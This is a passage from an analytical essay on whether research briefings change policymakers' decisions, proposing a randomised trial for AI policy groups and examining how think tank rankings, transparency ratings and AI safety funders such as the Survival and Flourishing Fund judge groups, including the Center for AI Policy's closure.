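Officials did give more weight to larger studies, but less than statistical theory would justify. Let π be the weight an official puts on a study, leaving 1 − π for the official's earlier estimate. If beliefs and errors follow normal distributions, and a study's precision depends only on its sample size n, an ideal reader's weights on studies j and k would satisfy

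[πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ)] ÷ [πₖ / (1 − πₖ)] = nⱼ / nₖ

The Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much weight. Suppose the Jamaican study moved an official a fifth of the way towards its result. If the official weighted studies in proportion to sample size, the Colombian study should then move them 73% of the way, but at 1.8 times the weight it would move them only 31%. A think tank may therefore lose little influence by building its case on a small, striking study.

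The officials gave their new estimates within minutes of reading the result, which says little about what they would remember a year later.

### What legislators write and say

Legislators' own words are harder to influence than a click, and researchers can read them in public records. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, ran a trial in 2019 with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. It tested a service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which works in stages:

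1. A member of the service's staff asks a congressional office what it is trying to do and what evidence it needs.
2. The service matches the office with researchers who know the subject and have had training in how Congress works.
3. The researchers meet the office's staff, then answer questions, write briefs, testify or comment on draft bills.

The control offices got publicly available research on the same subject, child and family policy. Over six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more of the offices that received the service introduced a bill with such language. The service did not change how likely an office was to introduce a bill on children and families.

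A bill counted as having "language about research" if it cited a finding or merely called for a new study. The measure can't show whether a bill used the evidence correctly, and a bill that died in committee counted as much as one that became law. The survey results were weaker. Staff who received the service valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues, but they didn't value it more for shaping a particular policy. The offices had enrolled in the study, so they may have been more open to research than most.

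*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten congressional offices, when offered help, made 79 requests for evidence.

Several of the same researchers tried a cheaper method on state legislators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, sent up to 75 emails with short research summaries to 3,034 legislators on health committees and their staff, and none to another 1,016. The legislators who got the emails published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. A computer identified these posts by searching for phrases, so a post that misused a statistic could count as using research.

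### Support for a bill and adoption of a policy

Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) reports a field experiment in a state legislature that measured whether legislators supported particular bills. In a Niskanen Center interview, *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer explains that he worked for a caucus there, met with about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He picked four of the 16 at random for each legislator.

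This gave him about 1,200 pairs of a legislator and a bill, 300 of them with a briefing. He could compare each legislator's support for the four bills in the briefings with their support for the other 12. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor a bill, which means publicly adding their names to it. The effect also spread to legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment, probably this one, in which a non-partisan technical briefing made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill.

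Only Hjort and colleagues' other experiment followed research through to an adopted policy. It involved 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what to include in such letters and how well they had worked in earlier trials. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

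Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21). Tax officials and mayors gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

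The 10-point effect applies to mayors who attended. Since most of those invited did not attend, 100 invitations produced about four additional adoptions. The researchers later emailed invited mayors who had missed the session a link to the written policy brief, but few clicked on it.

It is also unclear how much the evidence contributed. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation to send reminder letters, without the evidence, might have worked as well. But mayors who attended had more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect more than a year later, as did their tax officials, which suggests they had absorbed some of the research.

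### What carries over to AI policy

Reminder letters are a very easy policy to adopt because they are cheap, several trials had shown that they work, and a mayor can introduce them without winning a vote. A law on advanced AI has none of these advantages. No trial has shown, for example, that requiring companies to report safety tests prevents accidents, and a bill has to get through committees while companies lobby against it. The Brazilian result is more relevant to small administrative changes, such as a checklist for a state agency that buys AI software.

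Controversy may reduce attention as well as support. *All a-board (2023)* tested how American school board members responded to emails about educational research. Few members clicked through, so the results are preliminary, but emails that mentioned attendance boundaries, a contentious subject, tended to do worse. Emails that offered $20 for the recipient's opinion also did worse than the control email, perhaps because board members worried about seeming to accept a gift.

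AI was less divisive in 2021 than it is now. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how AI policymaking in the states stopped appearing bipartisan. Many legislators had probably heard little about AI when Schiff and Schiff emailed them. The same emails today would compete with industry briefings, party positions and constituents' experience of chatbots, so legislators might click on them more often but be less likely to change their views.

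It also matters who presents the research. A municipal association that mayors trusted backed the Brazilian session, and Hjort and colleagues warn that research from think tanks might get a different reception. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that lawmakers trust university research more than research from think tanks and advocacy groups. This is one reason for caution in applying the congressional trial's results to AI think tanks. Another is that the trial's researchers came to answer an office's questions and were instructed not to lobby. A think tank that does the same, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says it does in some of its briefings, could reasonably hope for a similar result, but the trial did not test briefings that promote a bill.

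No published trial seems to have tested whether officials decide differently after reading an AI-written briefing. The closest recent evidence concerns voters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views (2026)* reports that finding from a field experiment that enrolled 4,423 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. If officials respond similarly, a slight slant in the AI tools they use every day may do little to change their minds. But the effect could be larger when an official reads an AI-written briefing on an unfamiliar bill, because they may not have a settled view.

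### A trial that an AI policy group could run

An AI policy group could copy Zelizer's design in one state legislature, since there are enough AI bills for it. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI, an average of more than 60 per state.

The group would choose ten pending AI bills and prepare a short briefing on each. For every legislator who agreed to meet, a computer would pick five bills at random, and the group would brief the legislator on only those five. The unit of randomisation would be each pairing of a legislator with a bill. The outcome would be whether the legislator had cosponsored the bill by the end of the session, which anyone could check in public records.

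The briefings should give the case for and against each bill, so that they don't count as lobbying.

The number of pairs needed in each group, with and without a briefing, is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share of pairs that end in cosponsorship without a briefing, and p₁ is the share that do with one. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose legislators cosponsor 10% of these bills without a briefing and 16% with one, a relative increase of 60%. The table also shows two less favourable cases.

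| Assumption | Cosponsored after briefing | Pairs per group | Legislators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings raise cosponsorship by 60% | 16% | 489 | 98 |
| The same, but a fifth of the briefings never happen | 14.8% | 735 | 147 |
| Briefings raise cosponsorship by 30% | 13% | 1,769 | 354 |

A trial with about 100 legislators is feasible for a small team. A trial with 354 would need several states or several years.

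Picking bills separately for each legislator reduces the required sample. Legislators who cosponsor almost anything about AI don't distort the comparison, because each legislator is briefed on some bills and not others. If the group instead briefed half the legislators on all ten bills and the other half on none, each legislator's ten decisions would partly repeat the same information. With a correlation of 0.2 between one legislator's decisions, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, from 98 legislators to about 274.

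Legislators talk to each other, as office mates did in Zelizer's experiment, and that would make the briefings look less effective than they are. The group could reduce this problem by giving everyone in a shared office briefings on the same bills, but it would then need a somewhat larger sample.

A more ambitious version would test whether the research has an effect beyond that of the visit. Half the briefings would present evidence, and the other half would only describe the bill and make a recommendation. Those recommendations would probably count as lobbying. If the cosponsorship rate were 16% with evidence and 13% without it, detecting the difference would take about 2,160 pairs of each kind. Several groups would have to pool their results, but the findings would help them decide how much of their money to spend on research.

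Opponents could still lobby the same legislators, so the trial would measure the effect of briefings under ordinary political pressure. However, cosponsoring a bill takes fairly little effort, and a legislator may do it even when the bill has no chance of passing. The group should therefore also record committee votes and amendments, although there would probably be too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

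### Why few groups run trials

A trial requires withholding information from some policymakers. During a live campaign, few directors would agree to leave a persuadable legislator without a briefing because of random assignment. Even Scott and colleagues, whose main purpose was research, put only a quarter of their legislators in the control group because they thought it unethical to withhold information from more during a pandemic.

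Access is also hard to get. Hjort and colleagues relied on the municipal association's convention, and Zelizer worked in his legislature for a couple of years. Following up can be slow too. The Brazilian phone survey took nine interviewers ten months.

Many of the decisions that AI groups care about can't be studied with randomised trials because a single office or person makes them, such as the European AI Office or the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. A group that mainly tries to influence such decision-makers has to trace individual decisions instead, and would learn little about them from a trial in a state legislature.

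Incentives probably also discourage groups from testing whether their briefings have any effect. A group that pays for a trial and finds no effect weakens its next grant application, but without a trial it can keep listing its briefings as achievements. Funders could change this by paying for trials separately and promising not to cut a group's support because of a disappointing result.

Some trials would cost almost nothing. A group already has to turn some applicants away when more offices ask for a briefing than its staff can visit, or more aides apply for a course than it can take. If it chose among the suitable applicants by lottery and recorded who was and wasn't chosen, a university partner could later compare the bills that the two sets of offices introduced.

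## Rankings, transparency ratings and funders' judgements

Most people who want to know whether a policy group is any good rely on someone else's rating, because tracing a single decision can take months and a trial can take years. Academics, campaigners, foundations and former employees have produced ratings, which measure quite different things.

### The Global Go To Think Tank Index

The best-known ranking was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann's programme at the University of Pennsylvania published every year. The programme began in 1989 at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, itself a think tank, and moved to the university in 2008. McGann's team asked politicians, academics, donors and the think tanks themselves to nominate candidates and then vote on them. A panel of experts settled the final order.

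The last edition, for 2020, counted more than 11,000 think tanks. A voter who knows the work of thirty has to judge the rest by reputation, which favours organisations that are already famous, and a high ranking makes them more famous before the next vote. Enrique Mendizabal, who founded On Think Tanks, responded to one year's results with "surprise surprise, Brookings is still the best". Goran Buldioski, who ran a fund for think tanks, also criticised the method. Many voters also had an interest in the result because they worked for the nominees or funded them.

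McGann died in 2021 and the programme closed. Its old rankings and country totals, such as the 2018 counts of 1,871 think tanks in the United States and 507 in China, are of little use for judging AI policy groups, many of which were founded after the last edition.

Nobody seems to publish a current ranking of AI policy groups. Specialists could easily hold a vote, but it would probably have worse versions of the index's faults, because so many of the voters would have worked for, trained at or taken money from the organisations they were ranking.

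### Transparency ratings

Transparency raters don't ask for opinions. They look for particular facts about an organisation's money and record whether the organisation has published them.

Transparify, a nonprofit based in the country of Georgia, gives a think tank up to five stars for disclosing who its donors are, how much they gave and which research they paid for. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, fund Transparify. In its first round in 2014, Transparify rated 169 think tanks in 47 countries. Of these, 21 got five stars, 14 got four, the level it calls "broadly transparent", and the rest, about four-fifths, got three or fewer.

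Transparency raters can miss information. In 2015 Transparify gave one star to LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy centre at the London School of Economics. LSE IDEAS replied that anyone could find its finances on its homepage. Readers could settle that dispute by checking the homepage, but they have no similar way to check a vote on reputation.

Who Funds You? grades think tanks from A to E. Volunteers ran it from 2012 to 2019, and the news site openDemocracy relaunched it in 2022 and spun it out in 2025. It has four criteria:

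- whether the organisation discloses its income
- whether it publishes financial details online
- whether it names individual donors and the amount each gave
- whether it does the same for companies

After the first report, Martin Bright of *The Spectator* wrote that left-leaning think tanks seemed more transparent than right-wing ones.

Three AI policy groups with different outlooks show how these criteria work outside Britain. GovAI's annual report gives its spending, $11.9 million in 2025, though the first criterion is about income. The Foundation for American Innovation has to declare its income in its tax return, but a reader may need to know its former legal name, Lincoln Network, to find the return. IAPS is part of Rethink Priorities, so the parent's tax return wouldn't show IAPS's income separately. IAPS does best of the three on corporate donors because its written policy is to take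 no money from for-profit companies.

Some of the best evidence about individual donors comes from the funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn of $756,000 for GovAI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $572,000 for IAPS. The GovAI grant equals about 6% of the group's annual spending, so readers would have to trace the other 94% elsewhere. A fair transparency grade would depend on each group's own list of all its donors, since a group shouldn't get credit for what its funder discloses.

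A good transparency grade means that readers can check for conflicts of interest. It doesn't measure the quality of the work. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, which analyses taxes and public spending, and Unlock Democracy, which campaigns for constitutional reform, have both had an A. A group could disclose every donor and amount and still publish generic reports, while a group that keeps its funding secret could reach correct conclusions.

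### How Coefficient Giving chooses grants

Grantmakers do try to judge quality, and they can ask questions that a member of the public can't. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages:

1. An investigator on the staff finds a promising organisation, talks to it and writes a short note for senior colleagues.
2. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months on research. The organisation gives about 20 hours of its time, explaining why the work would matter, what might go wrong and what it would do with grants of different sizes.
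3. The investigator writes a fuller case, and senior staff decide whether to approve it, often within two weeks.
4. The legal entity that will pay the grant carries out its own checks.
5. The investigator asks for updates, commonly every six months, and investigates again before any renewal.

The third stage is effectively where grants are decided, since over 99.5% of those that pass it are paid. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the usual approval. By default, grantees don't have to write formal reports, which spares them paperwork but may leave outsiders with no document to compare with the original case for the grant.

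Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six criteria: the applicant's theory of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk, its track record, its strategic judgement, its awareness of what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness, and scale. Staff weighed them "holistically", without assigning fixed points to each, and planned to give no feedback on most first-stage applications. They invited policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement, among other subjects, so the largest funder wants actionable work, at least on paper.

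In the same document, Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its broad view of AI would probably improve their chances, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. This is a mild, openly stated form of the selection that critics of the field's funding complain about.

Funders in this field also accept a high risk of failure. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments might ignore completely or might adopt with enormous effect. The fund compares itself to a venture capital firm, which expects most of its investments to fail. The usual name for this is "hits-based giving", and the underlying sum is

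expected value = change in the chance of success × value of success

Suppose a grant to one group would raise a modest bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, and the same money would raise an ambitious bill's chance by 0.1 points. The ambitious bill is the better use of the money if it would do more than 20 times as much good. Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 points, and experts disagree about how much more good the ambitious bill would do. The calculation is still useful because grantmakers have to state their assumptions to do it.

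These funders also have difficulty learning from results. If each of 20 grants has a 5% chance of a big success, the chance that none succeeds is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A funder whose grants each had a 10% chance would still have a 12% chance of no successes. Twenty grants are therefore too few to reliably tell a good judge from a mediocre one, even if everyone agreed on what counts as success.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to score each application. One manager rated it from −5 to +5, others could add their own ratings, and the fund approved applications whose average was above a threshold, at one point 2.9. A manager at the fund once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make "best guess qualitative judgements".

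### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in outside judges for each round, whom it calls recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* puts their number at between four and twelve. The "S" stands for simulation, because the judges' valuations go into software that simulates how each would spend the money. A round works roughly like this:

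1. A group applies and asks for a small advance called a speculation grant. Getting one guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application. Over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.
2. Each recommender tells the software how much good each extra dollar would do at each group. In 2021 they set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
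3. The recommenders meet several times, argue about the cases where they differ most, and revise their numbers.
4. The software spends the money. In 2021 the simulated recommenders took turns, each giving $1,000 to whichever group that recommender thought would make best use of it, until the money ran out.
5. The funder, Tallinn, decides how far to defer to each recommender and can change the final amounts.

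For example, a recommender might have $300,000 to divide between groups A and B. The value of the next dollar is 10 − 0.025a for A and 5 − 0.025b for B, where a and b are the amounts each has already received, in thousands of dollars. The best split makes these values equal, which gives A $250,000 and B $50,000. If A persuades the recommender that it could use up to $800,000 instead of $400,000, its curve becomes 10 − 0.0125a. A then gets the whole $300,000, because even its last dollar has a value of 6.25, which is more than the value of B's first dollar, 5.

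So a group can gain simply by making a believable case that it could spend more. A recommender from the 2021 round listed "ask for lots of money" among his tips for applicants. He also thought reputations within effective altruism strongly influenced that round. There was more money than good applications at the time, so a group mostly had to meet a minimum standard rather than outdo other applicants.

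The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each set of judges recommended. In 2025, six judges served in a Main Track and three each in tracks for freedom and fairness. All could fund any eligible applicant. A simulated thirteenth judge used the average of everyone's valuations. The table compares the 2025 results with totals from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), in thousands of dollars.

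| Group | 2024 total | 2025 total | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Not listed | 756 | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 518 | 777 | 402 | 355 | 0 | 21 |
| IAPS | 183 | 572 | 34 | 538 | 0 | 0 |
| Encode | 50 | 516 | 12 | 504 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 54 | 1,607 | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 |
| Center for AI Safety | 1,146 | 289 | 210 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

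A judge may give a group zero without thinking badly of it. Once one judge has funded a group, the next dollar is worth less to the others, so they may spend their share elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour groups that at least one judge is excited about over groups that everybody thinks are fairly good. Judges can publicly disown a grant they disagree with, but none did so for any group in the table.

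The results depend heavily on who the judges are and how far Tallinn trusts them. The fund expected the three freedom judges to direct between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but they directed $14 million. The fairness judges, who included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, directed $1.8 million, slightly less than expected. None of the Main Track judges named in 2024 is among those named in 2025. Between the two rounds, the recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute grew thirtyfold, while the one for the Center for AI Safety fell by three-quarters. Some of this must reflect changes in the groups' needs and in the total available, which rose from $19 million to $34 million, but it would be odd if either group's quality had changed that much in a year.

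Some judges also have a stake in the outcome. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a Main Track recommender in the round that recommended $1.6 million for the institute. Nearly all of that money came from the freedom judges. In 2021, recommenders with a conflict of interest couldn't fund the group concerned or join the discussion about it. If that rule still applied, Soares had no direct say in the institute's grant, but he would still have discussed its competitors with the people deciding on it.

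### Guides for other donors

The closest thing to a public ranking of AI policy groups is a by-product of this process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran its software with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million for *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With the extra $15 million, METR would get another $1.21 million, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm $840,000, GovAI $290,000, the Foundation for American Innovation $230,000 and Encode $170,000. The order shows where these judges would put more money after Tallinn's grants, so a group may rank low because it already has enough.

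Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends the Horizon fellowship but doesn't recommend 501(c)(4) organisations, so its advice excludes the groups that lobby most, whatever their merits. Longview Philanthropy includes numerical predictions of key outcomes when it recommends a grant. If it published those predictions along with the results, outsiders would have one of the few records they could use to assess a funder's judgement.

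In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy wrote a short guide to seven advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and PauseAI US. It describes what each group does and, for most of them, whether it needs money. He warned that he lacked much of the relevant context and couldn't share everything he knew. He also said he planned to donate personally to the Secure AI Project, which promotes state laws.

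None of these guides works like GiveWell, which recommends global health charities largely by estimating what it costs them to save a life. Participants at a 2025 conference spent an hour trying to design a "GiveWell for AI safety". They discussed counting citations, but then had to decide how many press mentions equal one academic citation. An AI policy group that hopes to prevent a single catastrophe has no equivalent of the malaria cases that a malaria charity can count.

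### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress to license the most advanced AI systems, and by its own count held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 for it in 2024. Other major funders turned it down, and in 2025 it ran out of money and closed. Its director, Green-Lowe, published the funders' emails, so outsiders know more than usual about why this happened.

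Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the fullest explanation. It respected CAIP's work on policy details but doubted its "political aptitudes" and considered its lobbying record too weak. It also said it set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, because donors can't deduct gifts to them and money for them is scarce. Longview thought CAIP was doing good work, but its donors couldn't fund all the promising opportunities it saw. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to be conflating the everyday unreliability of AI with the danger of extinction, which Green-Lowe disputed. Macroscopic Ventures said only that it had consulted its advisers.

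Green-Lowe blames the make-up of the funders' teams. From LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, he estimated that the teams have about four academic thinkers for every political advocate, and argued that people fund the kind of work they know. He also found nobody on the AI safety teams of five large funders who had made grants at a traditional foundation. But the four-to-one ratio is not much higher than the ratio of researchers to advocates he found in the field as a whole, so the funders may just be hiring from the field. Biographies also don't show how people make decisions. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP for the research-like part of its work and criticised the political part, which could mean that its team undervalued advocacy or that it correctly judged CAIP to be weak at lobbying.

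The former employee who wrote the donor guide gives CAIP more of the blame. He reports that it hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two members of the founding team left early. One was co-founder Thomas Larsen, who, according to Green-Lowe, had found political change harder than he expected. The former employee at first believed funders were broadly against advocacy, but people who knew them persuaded him that CAIP's own mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. He still considers the bar for funding advocacy too high. He says "we don't really know" whether CAIP had any impact.

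When CAIP appealed to small donors, one commenter advised caution because every other major funder had turned it down, and funders often know things they can't say in public. Such rejections are stronger evidence if the funders decided independently. Suppose a donor thinks a group is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each funder rejects 40% of good groups and 90% of bad ones. One rejection lowers the chance that the group is good to 31%, and five independent rejections lower it to under 2%. But if four of the funders just copied the fifth, the chance is still 31%.

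CAIP's funders did not judge it fully independently. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders told CAIP that they had mainly deferred to "what DC people told me", and another funder cited third parties' opinions. If several funders asked the same few people in Washington, those people had more influence over CAIP's future than any grantmaker, and CAIP never learned what they had said.

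### Whether funders should use a points system

Green-Lowe wants funders to score applications against published criteria. He spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where everyone could see the scores. A programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as it had promised and up to 3 for getting its clients health insurance. He argues that if CAIP had known in 2023 what its funders expected for their money, it could have changed its plans or turned the money down.

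One grantmaker objected that groups would chase the points, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior aides. Green-Lowe's answer is to score the quality of meetings too, and to let funders overrule the total if they write down why. Scoring would work better for things an assessor can count, such as beds in a shelter, than for "strategic judgement", which would remain an opinion. A stronger reason to use scores is that funders would have to apply the same questions to lobbying groups and research groups. In its email to CAIP, Open Philanthropy discussed at most three of its six published criteria.

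A large funder could afford to have staff design and explain the criteria. Green-Lowe calculates that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance, then over $100 million a year, would pay for a couple of people to do this full-time.

### Comparing the judges

| Judge | Private information | Stake in the result | Reasons that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Go To voters | Little about most nominees | Some worked for nominees or funded them | None, only ranks |
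| Transparify and Who Funds You? | None needed | Small, though their backers have had political views | Yes, against each group's website |
| Coefficient Giving | A great deal | Its reputation depends on its past choices | General criteria; the written case for each grant is internal |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders | A great deal | Some work for applicants | Amounts from each track, but few reasons |
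| Former CAIP staff | A lot about CAIP, less about its rivals | They lost their jobs | Yes, including the funders' emails |

Grantmakers know more about these groups than the other judges do, but publish the fewest reasons for their judgements. They have some excuse, since frank public criticism from a large funder could force a struggling group to close, and people would stop speaking candidly to grantmakers if their remarks might appear online. Neither concern applies to predictions about the groups that do get money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already allows its recommenders to publish their own valuations, provided they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who want it. If several recommenders did so every year, other donors could see whose preferred groups had later done well.
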